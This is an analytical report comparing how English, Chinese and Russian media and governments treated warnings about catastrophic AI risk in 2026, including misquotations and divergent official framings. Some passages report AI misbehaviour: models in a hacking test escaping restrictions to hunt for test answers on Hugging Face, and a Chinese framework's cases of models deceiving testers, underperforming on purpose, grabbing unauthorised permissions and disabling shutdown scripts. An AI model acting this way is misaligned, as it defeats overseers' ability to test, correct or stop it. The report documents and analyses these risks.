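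The technology outlet ifanr asked whether the people giving the warnings stood to gain. Its article *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) (translated: "Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Goes Viral, Seven AI Heavyweights Warn in Four Days: Might AI Exterminate Humanity?") noted that Coxon had left about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, so he no longer profited from a high valuation. Another account, Zimubang, said his job mattered because most earlier warnings had come from alignment researchers, who work on making AI safe, whereas Coxon had worked on making it more capable.

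The most frightening version came from AI Era, the WeChat account whose timeline of "AI 2027" had left out China. Its article *浏览破亿！Anthropic对齐负责人亲认：十年内AI灭绝人类概率超10%* (translated: "Over 100 Million Views! Anthropic's Alignment Head Admits: Over 10% Chance AI Exterminates Humanity within Ten Years") translated all seven of Coxon's posts. It also claimed that Hubinger had admitted his company had built a monster and didn't even have a rope to hold it, but the reply it translated contains nothing of the kind. Red Star News also embellished, describing alignment as a public-relations phrase to soothe the public, which is in none of Coxon's seven posts.

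On 14 September the financial site Wall Street News reported an interview that Coxon had given to the American broadcaster NBC. According to Xu, in *AI如“外星心智”降临地球！* ("AI Comes to Earth like an 'Alien Mind'!"), Coxon wanted laboratories to regulate themselves for now, because they could start quickly. For the longer term he wanted an independent international regulator and a binding agreement not to race. Xu didn't mention that Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. The omission fits the pattern Duff found, but Xu may have had no reason to bring this up in an article about Coxon.

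### The Russian press

Most of Vesti's article on Hinton is a straightforward report on the British bill, which it says has the support of more than 130 parliamentarians but little chance of passing because the government doesn't back it. The article then turns to Elena Shpagina, a psychologist at a Moscow technical university, who says that Russians are tired of AI and that people who resist it are reacting to mental overload and a lost sense of control. She means a person's feeling of making their own choices, whereas Hinton meant humanity's control over machines. Nobody in the article disputes Hinton's warning, but it appears beside the much more familiar complaint that people are tired of AI.

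Coxon's resignation reached Russian readers within a day. The weekly *Argumenty Nedeli* put his claim about the end of the decade in the headline of *Бывший исследователь OpenAI* (2026) ("Former OpenAI Researcher"), as did INFOX.ru in *Ведущий специалист Anthropic* (2026) ("Leading Anthropic Specialist"). Kulmanakova's *Чего ждать к концу 2027 года?* (2026) ("What to Expect by the End of 2027?"), for the television network Channel Five, described Coxon as a mathematician who had left AI out of fear for humanity and now planned to take up poetry. His posts mention no such plan, though he may have told an interviewer. ifanr's article opens with a Silicon Valley joke, perhaps unrelated, in which people who quit AI companies say they have looked into the abyss and are retiring to write poems.

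On 12 September, after Coxon appeared on CNN, *Argumenty Nedeli* returned to the subject and blamed the danger on the race between the American "corporate monsters" (translated) Anthropic and OpenAI. Two days earlier, the Shanghai site The Paper had also put the blame on American companies, with a headline in which Coxon "blasts" (translated) US technology giants for betting with human lives. Coxon himself blamed American companies, and he had worked only for American ones.

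*Argumenty i Fakty* published an alarming article and a reassuring one less than 17 hours apart. At 9.15 p.m. on 14 September, the newspaper asked on its website whether a machine uprising was coming soon, and reported that developers wanted to slow down but Trump didn't, for fear of falling behind China. The next day it quoted Andrei Masalovich, a Russian expert, who thought that AI "on its present algorithmic basis" (translated) posed no threat of extinction for at least ten years. On 23 September it published a scientist's five scenarios for how AI could destroy humanity.

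Masalovich may not contradict Hubinger as flatly as he seems to, because his assurance is conditional. Coxon fears *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI takes over enough research to build successors more capable than itself. Masalovich's assurance doesn't cover those successors if they work on different principles. The disagreement would then be about how soon such systems might arrive, which his headline and summary don't address.

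### The articles side by side

Entries marked with an asterisk describe whole articles. The others describe headlines, summaries and openings, and a dash means the item does not appear there. Chinese and Russian headlines are translated, and some headlines are shortened.

| Outlet and date | Headline | Extinction? | Who is quoted or cited | Local expert rebuts? | Motive of those who warn | Remedy |
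|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | | | | | | |
| *The New York Times*, 9 Sept | "Anthropic Researchers Raise Alarm Over A.I. Acceleration" | "Doomsday scenarios" | Coxon | – | – | Slowdown, government rules |
| Zeteo, 10 Sept | "9 AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon" | Yes | Coxon | – | Not marketing, says Coxon | – |
| Hot Air, 11 Sept | "What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?" | – | – | – | Propaganda | – |
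| Scripps News, 17 Sept | "How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers" | Yes | People in the AI industry | – | – | – |
| **Chinese** | | | | | | |
| *Global Times*, 9 Sept* | "US Researcher Issues 'Doomsday Warning'" | Yes | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks | No | Real fear; critics suspect hype | None |
| Huxiu, 9 Sept | "Anthropic Researcher Resigns over Fear of AGI Losing Control" | Yes | Coxon | – | – | Government intervention or coordinated slowdown |
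| The Paper, 10 Sept | "Top AI Model Trainer Quits, Blasts US Tech Giants" | Yes | Coxon | – | – | – |
| ifanr, 10 Sept | "Seven AI Heavyweights Warn in Four Days" | Yes | Coxon and other insiders | – | Coxon gave up shares | – |
| Wall Street News, 14 Sept* | "AI Comes to Earth like an 'Alien Mind'!" | Yes | Coxon, Hubinger | No | Real fear | Self-regulation, then an international regulator |
| **Russian** | | | | | | |
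| Vesti, 7 Sept* | "Godfather of AI Warns of Superintelligence Risk to Humanity" | Yes | Hinton, a Russian psychologist | No | None | Scientific consensus first; British ban |
| Channel Five, 9 Sept | "Mathematician Leaves AI out of Fear for Humanity" | "End of the world" | Coxon | – | – | – |
| *Argumenty Nedeli*, 12 Sept | "Ever More Threatening Forecasts about AI" | Yes | Coxon | – | – | – |
| *Argumenty i Fakty*, 14 Sept | "Machine Uprising Soon?" | Yes | AI developers | – | – | Slowdown, opposed by Trump |
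| *Argumenty i Fakty*, 15 Sept | "Expert Masalovich on Whether AI Can Destroy Humanity" | Yes | Masalovich | Yes | – | – |

The three presses reported the warnings in broadly similar ways. Outlets in all three languages told their readers that AI might exterminate humanity, and most relied on people who had worked for American companies. The Chinese articles are no less sensational than the American ones, and AI Era's is the most sensational in either group. None of the five Chinese articles in the table describes the warnings as a plot against China.

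The column on local experts means something different in each language, because Coxon and Hubinger are already local experts, or nearly so, for American readers. Chinese and Russian editors had to decide whether to ask an expert from their own country, and only *Argumenty i Fakty* clearly found one who disagreed with the warnings. Neither of the full Chinese articles mentions Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who had warned of extinction in *People's Daily* that January.

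### Deadlines and job titles

Outlets gave different dates for the possible catastrophe. Coxon's "end of the decade" was three or four years away. *Argumenty Nedeli* wrote four years, which is fair, but Huxiu's headline and The Paper's opening gave ten. Their editors probably confused Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's ten-year estimate. Channel Five's date, the end of 2027, seems to come from an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, in which Coxon said that many of the most aggressive scenarios might be out of control by then. He meant the point at which people could no longer intervene, not the date of their deaths. The summary above Xu's article said that superintelligent AI might escape control within half a year, but in the interview itself Coxon expected only that AI's abilities would be "quite frightening" (translated) in six months to a year.

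Some Chinese and Russian outlets also gave Coxon a grander title. *The New York Times* called him a researcher, while The Paper called him a "top AI model trainer", INFOX.ru a "leading specialist" and *Argumenty Nedeli* a "former high-ranking employee" (all translated). According to Zimubang, he had worked at OpenAI until July, so he had been at Anthropic for about two months at most. The Daily Wire had attacked *The Wall Street Journal* for mentioning this too late. Readers who see only a grand title are even less able to judge how much he knew about the company.

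### How The New York Times' account of China reached Russian readers

On 27 September Lily Kuo of *The New York Times* wrote about why many people in China were unmoved by the warnings. Her article, which *The Straits Times* reprinted as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), opens with Silicon Valley scientists' fear of an AI that nobody can stop from starting a drone war. In Beijing, Kuo wrote, the response "could be simple": pull the plug, black out the internet and round up the people responsible.

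Retellings in other languages give more of the argument. According to the Ukrainian newspaper *Dzerkalo Tyzhnia*, many Chinese people find it almost unthinkable that the Communist Party could lose control of a technology, since it tamed the internet and locked down whole cities during the pandemic. Afra Wang, a technology writer in Silicon Valley, asked how anyone could persuade such a powerful party to fear something inside a computer. Others in China suspected the warnings were a trick to hold back competitors, and Chinese media wrote of American "scare marketing" (translated). Amodei wanted democracies to keep their lead over authoritarian states while slowing down, and to sell China no powerful chips. Taiwan's Central News Agency also reported that Sarah Sun, the founder of an AI safety community in Shanghai, told Kuo that such remarks made the warnings look like an excuse for containing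 China.

Lin (2026) supports Kuo's report, writing in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China Has No Time for AI Panic") that Chinese developers dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy. Beijing called some of the warnings "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke, and an essay of 13 September by the minister of state security did not mention extinction. But neither Kuo's interviews nor Lin's report measures how common the scepticism is. Commercial technology media had treated Coxon's warning very seriously only two weeks earlier, so developers may be dismissing a story that their own trade press considers sensational. Another, less political explanation for the calm is that Chinese AI may not be advanced enough to face the kind of risk that worried Americans. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, raised this possibility, as Thorbecke reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes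 rogue?* (2026).

By the next day at least three Russian outlets had retold Kuo's article. The business daily *Vedomosti* (2026) ran it under a neutral headline about Chinese scepticism towards "catastrophic AI risks" (translated). Life.ru, a popular site that receives money from Russia's digital ministry, used the headline "No 'Terminator': Why China Isn't Preparing for an 'AI Apocalypse'" (translated).

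Life.ru's version is broadly accurate, but it changed who was speaking. Kuo had imagined Beijing's response in her own words. Life.ru attributed to "Chinese experts" (translated) the view that the authorities could cut off the internet, shut down infrastructure and stop a dangerous technology by administrative means. Mamaev (2026), writing for Vesti, attributed a similar view to Beijing. Among the quotations in the fuller retellings, Afra Wang's remark is the closest to this view, but she was explaining why the Party is hard to frighten and did not say that a shutdown would work.

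That is the weak point of the argument. Two weeks earlier, Xu's article on Wall Street News had reported Amodei's warning that an off switch might fail completely once AI could spread by itself across the internet. Chinese investors who read it, unlike Life.ru's readers, had therefore seen the main objection to relying on an off switch.

Life.ru also gave its readers a simpler picture of China. It quoted Jie Cai, whom it presented as a researcher at Tsinghua University, as saying that the Chinese industry still saw AI as being at a very early stage. Mamaev specified that Cai was a former researcher there and had worked on AI safety. Life.ru left out Sun's complaint about Amodei and the gaps in China's testing rules that the Taiwanese agency reported. It did mention that Beijing watches for cyberattacks and biological risks, which fits poorly with a headline about China not preparing. Chinese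 policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Russian readers of the article learned what people in China thought from a ministry-funded site's summary of an American newspaper. The article ends with a link to an earlier story in which Herman Gref of Sberbank estimated that Russian AI models were about six months behind Chinese ones.

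### What a proper sample would need

These 14 articles illustrate the coverage but aren't a representative sample. They all deal with the warnings or the reaction to them, so they can't show how often each country's media covered extinction that month. The selection is also skewed towards articles that are easy to find with a search engine, which leaves out most television, Telegram channels and deleted posts.

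Five articles per language would be too few even if someone had drawn them at random. Suppose 45 per cent of all Chinese articles about Coxon quoted a sceptical Chinese expert. The chance that none of five random articles did would be 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent, so sceptics could be quite common even if five articles quoted none. A researcher would need about 80 articles from each press to distinguish reliably between one in which 20 per cent of articles contain a rebuttal and one in which 40 per cent do.

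A proper study would fix its list of outlets and its dates before looking at any coverage, and include state, commercial and, for Russian, exile media. Coxon's surname is a convenient search term in all three scripts (Coxon, 考克森, Коксон), though Chinese articles often keep the Latin spelling. The researchers would have to save the pages every day, before editors or censors changed them, and decide whether to count the *Global Times* report once or once for each site that ran it. Bilingual coders would then apply one set of rules to the full texts, and the researchers would measure the coders' agreement separately in each language. To find changes like Life.ru's, they would need to compare each retelling with its original, sentence by sentence.

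## What do the governments say about catastrophic AI risk?

Presidents and ministers talk about AI far less often than journalists write about it, so a reader can consider their main statements individually. Judging how much each one counts is harder. A sentence from Xi Jinping guides every Chinese official, whereas a scholar's essay in a Party magazine may not bind anyone. The speakers also fear different things, even when they use the same term. Officials may use "AI safety" to mean keeping machines under human control or preventing foreigners from controlling their country's machines.

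The table compares three texts from 2026 with *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's July 2025 policy. A dash means the published extracts contain nothing on the subject.

| Speaker or text | Loss of control | Misuse | Social disorder | Dependence on foreigners | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, president of China, 17 July 2026 | AI must stay under human control | Yes, in general terms | – | Objects to stretching the idea of "national security" | – |
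| Chen Yixin, Chinese minister of state security, 13 September 2026 | – | Hacking and spying | Deepfakes, political rumours, unaccountable algorithms | Foreign technology controls, leaks through foreign AI | AI is transforming war |
| Vladimir Putin, president of Russia, 26 November 2026 | – | A growing number of incidents | Foreign values spread by AI | Foreigners could switch Russia off | AI could do more harm |
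| *America's AI Action Plan*, July 2025 | Models are hard to predict | Cyberattacks, biological and other weapons | Fake evidence in court | Chinese models and equipment | Mainly an advantage to pursue |

### Xi Jinping and human control

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was his first time attending, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI risk. He asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee safety once algorithms take part in decisions. He then made four recommendations, the first about openness and innovation and the second about risk.

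In the passage on risk, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (translated). Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, quotes it in a *People's Daily* article, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (translated: "Speed Up Building a Safe and Controllable System for AI Development"). Xi evidently regards loss of control as something to prevent. The passages that Party writers quote don't explain what would happen if people lost control of AI, and they don't mention extinction or superintelligence. The Chinese government had already used the same wording about human control in its October 2023 proposals for global AI governance.

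Xi also wants AI to be "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控), a word almost as ambiguous as *anquan*. In the common phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), it describes technology that China can make and run without foreign help. Yang Jianlei (2026) uses the phrase this way in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (translated: "The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?"), an essay that raises concerns about foreign chips and software. An English translation that mentions "controllable AI" may therefore be about reliance on foreign technology. "Under human control" is much clearer because it specifies who has control.

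Party writers drew different lessons from the speech. Xi had compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a commentator for the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal, expanded on the comparison in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) (translated: "Let AI, This Thousand-*Li* Horse, Run Both Fast and Steadily"), which covers the dangers of biased algorithms, narrow news feeds, misuse of data and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. Five days after that, another writer on the same website used the speech to discuss machines that escape human control.

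Zhang's article, published on 1 December, falls between the two. He mentions systems running out of control, but in a long sentence that also covers false answers, misused data and deepfakes. His remedies are mostly administrative. He wants developers to keep records of what high-risk systems do, have people ready to take over from them, and assign responsibility for safety to particular jobs. He also proposes emergency drills. These measures would help as much with a malfunctioning hospital system as with an AI that resists being switched off, and Zhang doesn't discuss whether the second problem would need anything more.

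### What the minister of state security fears

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. His essay appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Sizov (2026) describes the essay as one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI and sees no sign that Chen timed it to coincide with American calls for a slowdown.

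Gelonghui, a Chinese financial news service, published Chen's list of six risks in *中国国家安全部部长* (2026) (translated: "China's Minister of State Security"). In order, they are:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and armies of bots to spread political rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" (translated), meaning attempts to change how a population thinks.
2. AI makes hacking cheaper and faster. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and fears for China's critical infrastructure.
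3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users give secrets away by entering them into foreign products.
4. Countries that lead in AI withhold technology from others and justify this as national security.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions unsettle society faster than lawmakers can respond.
6. AI transforms warfare, as in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

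In five of the six risks, people or states do the harm. Only the fifth concerns how AI systems themselves work, and there Chen worries about bias and about who is responsible for a machine's decision. He doesn't describe an AI that pursues its own goals. In a column for The Straits Times, Thorbecke concluded that Beijing's more immediate nightmare was people using the technology to tear society apart.

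Chen's list doesn't include extinction, but it does include dangers that could be catastrophic. If hackers used AI to shut down power, water and hospitals across several provinces in winter, they could kill enormous numbers of people without any AI disobeying an order. Chen describes models that can find many weaknesses at once and link them into a complete attack, which is also one of the main worries of American AI companies. He and Coxon disagree more about who will do the damage than about how powerful AI is becoming.

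The order of the list is also weaker evidence than it seems. In Cowhig's translation, Chen invokes the "holistic approach to national security", Xi's official doctrine, which treats political security as the foundation of every other kind. A minister who follows the doctrine would put threats to the Party's rule first, whatever he privately feared most. Chen is also an intelligence chief, whose job is to look for enemies, and an essay from the health or science ministry would probably contain a different list.

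In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's Great Fear of AI"), Puel (2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the Party's need to preserve its control. Chen's essay supports this interpretation, but other parts of the government have different worries. Three days before Chen's essay appeared, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to the dangers of losing control of AI and of combining AI with biology. A foreign reader who saw only Chen's essay would think Chinese officials ignore both dangers.

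Chen also sees AI as an opportunity. He begins with eight of Xi's themes on AI, the first being that it is a strategic industry in which China must seize its chance. He calls innovation the main driving force and "security" (Cowhig's translation of *anquan* here) the baseline.

News outlets chose different parts of the essay for their headlines. Caixin reported on the evening of publication that the minister had written about AI governance, and its summary stressed better government. Gelonghui's headline was about six great risks. On the American site Semafor, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) covered the essay together with China's refusal to slow down. Warning about AI while refusing to slow down is consistent if the danger comes mostly from foreign enemies, because a country that expects attacks from American AI has little reason to let its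 own fall behind.

### *Qiushi* and human survival

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the twice-monthly theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee, and its issues often open with a text by Xi. In mid-November 2026 it published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This warning about misalignment goes well beyond the published extracts of Xi's July speech and Chen's essay.

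An earlier article on the subject had appeared on the journal's website, which also carries reprints and commentary and has less authority than the printed journal. On 24 July Zhong Yan (2026), probably a pen name, published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (translated: "Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?"). Zhong wrote that something people had long worried about had finally happened, and described how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions but denied them direct internet access. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and searched for it there. Zhong compared them to a pupil who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

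The commentary then explains why people fear misaligned AI. Zhong retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which uses up the Earth to make more of them. The AI has no malice and is only removing obstacles. Zhong adds that each instruction people give an AI agent may be safe, yet hundreds or thousands of small steps can still produce a result that the designers never imagined. Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that people lose control completely, and the scepticism of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Zhong concludes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

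Zhong blames the United States, arguing that its policy leaves too much to the market, and cites the Hugging Face break-in as proof. Zhong thinks the European Union makes the opposite mistake, regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation. This makes China look like the sensible country between two extremes. Still, Zhong's demand that leading companies build "necessary guardrails" (translated) into their models applies to companies everywhere, at least on paper.

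One reading of the November article is that it was a policy signal, and that the leadership was preparing officials to take loss of control more seriously. Editors at the Central Committee's journal are unlikely to print a warning about human survival by accident, and the article fits a sequence of more explicit texts, from Zeng Yi's January interview in *People's Daily* to Zhong's commentary in July. It also came out just before the international meetings in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the editors may have had foreign readers in mind.

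The article may also represent only the view of the journal and its writers. Party publications disagree about AI more than outsiders might expect. In June *Red Flag Manuscript*, *Qiushi*'s sister magazine, printed an essay by Yang Jianlei arguing that AI is a new tool of production, in the Marxist sense, with no consciousness or values of its own. He rejects the idea that it is "digital life" (translated) or an all-powerful black box. He argues that panic about machines replacing people comes from ignorance and could lead to serious errors of strategy. *Qiushi*'s website published his essay six weeks before Zhong's, and the Party is unlikely to have adopted both positions.

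Officials' later writing slightly favours the second reading. A new official line usually spreads quickly, because lower-ranking writers copy the approved phrases. Zhang's article appeared about two weeks after the November warning, and *Qiushi*'s website reprinted it the same day. He built it around Xi's words from July and didn't mention human survival. One article is weak evidence, and he may have written it before the warning. For now, the *Qiushi* warning is better evidence that Party writers are allowed to discuss AI as a threat to human survival than that Xi has accepted the idea.

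### Putin and the button

Putin spoke on 26 November at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference in Moscow. He said that everyone was talking about *bezopasnost*. As AI systems became more autonomous and AI agents appeared, he said, AI could become "an even more powerful tool in human hands" (translated), both for creating things and for causing harm, including in the military sphere. RIA Novosti published the quotation within the hour.

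People like Coxon and Hubinger fear autonomous agents. Putin began from the same technical trend but drew a different conclusion, because in his sentence a person is still using AI as a tool. Press reports of the speech quote him on many dangers, but none of these involves AI acting against the wishes of whoever runs it.

He worried most about who controls the technology. He said Russia must not end up in a situation where outsiders "press a button and everything stops working" (translated). According to *Kommersant*, he thought it just as dangerous for outsiders to secretly use their software for their own purposes. He reminded the audience that foreign "partners" (translated) had left and put Russian businesses in a difficult position. Many Western technology companies did leave after the invasion of Ukraine, so the fear has a basis. A Russian factory that ran on an American AI model could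 stop if the supplier cancelled its account.

Putin's button reflects a worry that a foreigner will be able to turn an AI off. This is almost the opposite of the worry about off switches in the Western debate, where researchers who fear loss of control worry that nobody will be able to turn off a dangerous AI. Someone who fears loss of control might therefore want all developers to build in a reliable way of shutting their systems down, while someone who shares Putin's worry would refuse to use any system that a foreign company can shut down.

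Putin's other main worry was whose values AI will have. He argued that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of people and shapes how they think. He wanted scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material so that developers could train Russian models on Russian values. Putin seems to assume that developers can give a model whatever values they choose, which alignment researchers doubt.

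Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread in All Areas* (2026) gives the widest selection from the speech. Putin noted a serious rise in incidents involving AI worldwide and wanted protection for the state, infrastructure, businesses and citizens. But he opposed "excessive prohibitions" and thought trying to block the technology was plainly hopeless. He proposed updating the national AI strategy, called for new data centres, and ordered the development of nuclear power stations to supply AI with electricity. In Sputnik's account, his only argument for being wary of the race to build the largest models was financial. He warned that the most advanced models were becoming ever more expensive, that their commercial success was uncertain, and that banks could lose money on them.

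### One speech, five headlines

Outlets gave the speech very different headlines. The times are in Moscow time, and all the headlines except Sputnik's are translated.

| Outlet | Time | Headline | Danger in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIA Novosti | 18:34 | "Putin: AI May Become an Even More Powerful Weapon in Human Hands" | Military use |
| Lenta.ru | 18:44 | "Putin Warned of Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence" | Not specified |
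| Sputnik | 18:52 | "Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread in All Areas - Putin" | None |
| RT | 19:03 | "Putin: Russia Must Itself Control the *Bezopasnost* of Its AI Models" | Dependence on foreigners |
| *Kommersant* | 22:39 | "Putin: AI Must Not Be Used against Russia" | Foreign enemies |

RIA Novosti's headline mistakenly uses *oruzhiem* (оружием, "weapon") where Putin's quoted sentence has *orudiem* (орудием, "tool"), a difference of one letter. The article's opening sentence and the agency's AI-generated summary at the top of the page both have "tool". Putin was talking about creating things as well as causing harm, so the other meaning of *orudie*, an artillery gun, makes no sense here.

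The change from "tool" to "weapon" may have been a typing error, or an editor may have wanted a stronger headline. Sputnik's English text also has "weapon", probably because Sputnik and RIA Novosti belong to the same state media group. RT printed "tool" in its Russian article, but the article links to an RT story whose web address contains the word for "weapon". Someone who read only RIA's headline or Sputnik's English text would think Putin had called AI a weapon, but his remark was closer to the familiar idea that people can use any powerful technology for good or ill.

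Lenta.ru's headline could also mislead readers about which risk Putin meant. He was talking about dependence on foreign suppliers, but after the September warnings a reader might well expect "risks connected with artificial intelligence" to include human extinction. A researcher who counted headlines about AI risk without reading the articles would include this one.

The five headlines exaggerate the differences between the outlets, however, because most outlets split the speech into several short items. RIA Novosti published a story about nuclear power for AI one minute before its "weapon" story. Lenta.ru ran a separate story on the risks of investing in AI, and within half an hour RT added items about sovereign models and about technology used against Russia's interests. A regular reader of any of these sites would have seen several versions of the speech that evening.

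### The United States and Britain

British and American leaders used to be more willing to talk about catastrophe. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the experts' statement on extinction in a speech and added that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also told people not to lose sleep over it. A few days later 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China but not Russia, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. The declaration recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

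The Trump administration has shifted the emphasis away from safety. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He does know the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. In an interview with *The New York Times* that May, he said he had read "AI 2027" and worried about such things, but he feared that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He seems not to have softened since. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) links to a *Guardian* report of 16 September 2026 that, judging by its web address, is about Vance dismissing AI regulation.

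Trump himself has been less consistent. He opposed September's calls for a slowdown for fear of falling behind China, but he has also said that superintelligence "may be too super". The remark suggests some unease about how powerful AI might become, but it mentions no particular danger or remedy. It is weak evidence about American policy, especially since his stated reason for opposing a slowdown was much clearer.

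*America's AI Action Plan* is a better guide to what American officials were told to do. It warns that the most powerful systems may help attackers carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tells the government to test for these dangers. It also says that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and calls for research into understanding and controlling AI. So officials were told to study some of the causes of catastrophe even while the vice president dismissed concerns about safety. But the plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", doesn't propose slowing down.

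All three governments worry that AI will spread hostile ideas from abroad. Putin worries that Western models will change how Russians think, and Chen that foreigners will use AI to turn Chinese people against the Communist Party. The White House worries that Chinese models will carry propaganda to Americans, and its plan tells officials to examine those models for signs that they repeat the Party's talking points.

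American politicians disagree about AI risk. Bernie Sanders wants a treaty to limit the danger, while the administration has put competition with China first. Even so, the administration agreed in May 2026 to work with China on guardrails, which suggests that officials think AI poses a serious danger. They may have been thinking of hackers and terrorists, though, so the agreement doesn't show that they believe AI will escape control.

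Franzen, a technology journalist, is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill one another. Chen also puts human enemies ahead of rogue machines. But Franzen's worry would extend to any government using AI to oppress its own citizens, a risk that is not among Chen's six.

In Britain the Labour government that took office in 2024 has stressed security and economic growth. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute, they said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and help with chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or free speech. Ministers are still concerned with catastrophic risk, but they now talk mostly about criminals and hostile states, and seldom about AI that nobody can stop. The government also declined to back September's bill to ban superintelligence.

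## How are alignment and AI safety institutions presented?

Presidents and ministers seldom talk about *alignment*. The word is used mainly by engineers, standards committees and research institutes, and those who write in Chinese or Russian have to translate it. Even in English, it doesn't specify whether an AI system should pursue its developers' goals, obey its user, or express the values its government approves of, and these can conflict.

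### *Duiqi*

The usual Chinese translation of "alignment" is *duiqi* (对齐), "to line up". The same word appears on the buttons that align text in a word processor, and staff at Chinese technology companies use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. Writers often specify what they want to align, as in *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), "value alignment".

Chinese researchers mostly use "alignment" in the same sense as American ones. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) mentions Chinese surveys of methods for keeping AI in line with human intentions as it grows more capable. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* describes how a team that included Yang Yaodong of Peking University trained a model to check its own reasoning for signs of deception, which reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8 per cent. In this research, alignment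 concerns what an AI system is really trying to do, and Zeng Yi used the word in the same sense in his *People's Daily* interview.

The meaning of *duiqi* varies more in official documents. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, describes two kinds in the latest version of its catalogue of AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). With too little *anquan duiqi* (安全对齐, "safety alignment") in training, a model fails to "internalise" safety rules (translated). False or biased training data can damage *jiazhiguan duiqi* (价值观对齐, "alignment of values"), making the model less accurate or even causing it to produce illegal information. In China, illegal information includes political speech that the Party forbids, so aligning a model's values in this sense partly means censoring it.

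The framework's strongest passage on misalignment comes under a third heading, "behaviour departing from expectations" (translated), and covers the behaviour that most worries alignment researchers. It doesn't use the word *duiqi*, so a search for that word alone would miss it. TC260 warns of models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their abilities and refuse users' instructions. A box beside the text describes models that rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others that performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test. One case closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in of July, though TC260 names no company.

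### Trusted AI and the right picture of the world

Russian has no settled translation of "alignment", in the sense of making AI pursue what people want. Writers can choose between *vyravnivanie* (выравнивание, "lining up" or "levelling", as of a floor), *soglasovanie* (согласование, "bringing into agreement") and the loanword *elaynment* (элайнмент). *Soglasovanie* is also the everyday word for getting officials to sign off a document, so a reader who saw it in a headline might think it meant official approval of software.

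Russian officials and engineers often use a different term, *doverennyy* AI (доверенный, "trusted"). In slides from January 2025, Arutyun Avetisyan, director of the Institute for System Programming at the Russian Academy of Sciences, listed "trustedness" among the qualities software needs, with a footnote equating it in this context with *bezopasnost*. A few weeks later, his colleague Vartan Padaryan presented trusted AI as a worldwide trend. His timeline included American guidance on managing AI risk, rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Because the term covers both human extinction and the labelling of AI-generated content, an audience can't tell from it which of them a speaker is worried about.

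Whose values a model should have is a separate question in these materials. In *Рабочая группа №1 по подготовке предложений в нормативные правовые акты* (translated: "Working Group No. 1 on Preparing Proposals for Regulations"), Sidoryuk, who works for a cybersecurity company, lists problems that new Russian rules should address, including the importance of the right "picture of the world" (translated) for GPT-type systems. His slide does not specify who decides which picture is right. Putin's wish for models trained on Russian values suggests an answer. This is the idea of conformity with national values, expressed without any of the three Russian words for alignment.

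American officials have used "alignment" in a political sense too. *America's AI Action Plan* describes testing Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". An answer that helps a chatbot pass a Chinese test of values could therefore cause it to fail the American one.

### One word, two Chinese programmes

In China, the term *anquan* covers both stopping chatbots from producing forbidden content and studying what might happen if people lose control of advanced AI.

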